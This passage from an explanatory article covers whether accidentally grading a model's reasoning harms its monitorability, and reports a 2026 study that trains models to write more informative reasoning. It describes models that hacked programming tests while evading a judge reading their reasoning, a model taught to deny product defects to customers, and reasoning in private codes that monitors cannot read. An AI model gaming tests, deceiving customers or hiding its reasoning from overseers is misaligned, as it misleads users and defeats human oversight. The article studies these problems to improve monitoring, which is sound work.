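The repeated run is probably the best evidence, because it comes closest to comparing the same training with and without the mistake. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

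All these tests could still miss a small effect. Two graders that can't read the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases because their prompts differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that access to the reasoning changed the reward in 1% of cases. Even 1% can be a lot of training. In the review's hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes. If the reasoning affected 1% of those scores, that would cover 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more training than almost any published study of the problem has used.

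Different features of the reasoning may also change at different speeds. OpenAI's deliberate experiments measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, not rare mentions of misaligned goals. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed those mentions, and asked OpenAI to run experiments measuring them.

The review also relies partly on trust in OpenAI. OpenAI added important details after the reviewer asked for them, but for commercial reasons it did not disclose the scale of its training. The reviewer found the post reasonable assuming the missing information supports it, but not at all convincing if OpenAI reported selectively.

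Other training practices may threaten readable reasoning more than accidentally grading it does. Developers often train new models on transcripts from older ones, which can pass on any habit of leaving things out, and rewarding only the final output can also change the reasoning. A developer who finds no place where the reward code used the reasoning therefore still has to measure whether detectors work.

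### Restoring readable reasoning

If the checks show that a model has learned to conceal misbehavior, the simplest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested another remedy, training the model to write reasoning that is more informative about its output.

For each prompt x, the model produces n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

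rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

The reward is high when the model is much more likely to produce an output after the reasoning from the same attempt than after the reasoning from other attempts. Suppose a one-word output has a probability of 40% after the reasoning from its own attempt and 10% after the reasoning from each of three others. The average of the four is 17.5%, so the reward is log(0.40/0.175), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output.

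The model could raise this reward by inventing a private code that people can't read. To discourage this, the researchers penalized the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. They also capped the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrated on the others.

The experiment started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to hack programming tests while evading a judge that read its reasoning. Five runs of another 3,000 training steps each gave these average results on new problems.

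| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that solved the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge's recall on hacks | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The judge still missed most of the hacks, but the model hacked far less often, and undetected hacks fell from 85% to 17% of all attempts. Without the penalty against private codes, the judge's recall rose further, to 54.5%, but it wrongly flagged 20.1% of the attempts that weren't hacks, and the model solved only 20.7% of the problems.

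To see where the improvement came from, Anwar and colleagues gave the old model the new model's reasoning and let it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, up from 12.0% with its own reasoning. Having the new model write the code made almost no further difference. So most of the gain in solved problems came from reasoning that led to honest solutions instead of hacks. The higher recall suggests that the model also became more open about its remaining hacks.

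The method also worked on GPT-OSS-120B after the model had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers. Training reduced the share of relevant conversations in which the model denied the defect from 55.6% to 24.5%. The judge detected 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before training.

This differs from the usual training against a detector because the reward uses no verdicts or labels of good or bad behavior, so the model gains nothing by learning what a particular judge misses. But the reward does put direct training pressure on the reasoning, and the measure it optimizes is only a proxy for whether a person can understand that reasoning. The penalty discourages the model from reasoning in a private code, though it doesn't rule this out.

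The judge also had some influence on the results, because Anwar and colleagues used its recall and false-positive rate during training to choose the penalty strength that they then evaluated. A judge that wasn't used to make that choice would give stronger evidence, as would having a person read the remaining hacks.

Training a model to write informative reasoning might also make it better at controlling what the reasoning reveals. Anwar and colleagues tested this by instructing models to follow constraints on how they write their reasoning. After adjusting for length, compliance was 6.1% before the training and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on the setting. But they ran this test on a model whose reasoning they had shortened to save tokens, not on the models that had learned to conceal misbehavior. It is also unclear whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning,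 especially if the loopholes that rewarded the hacking were still there.
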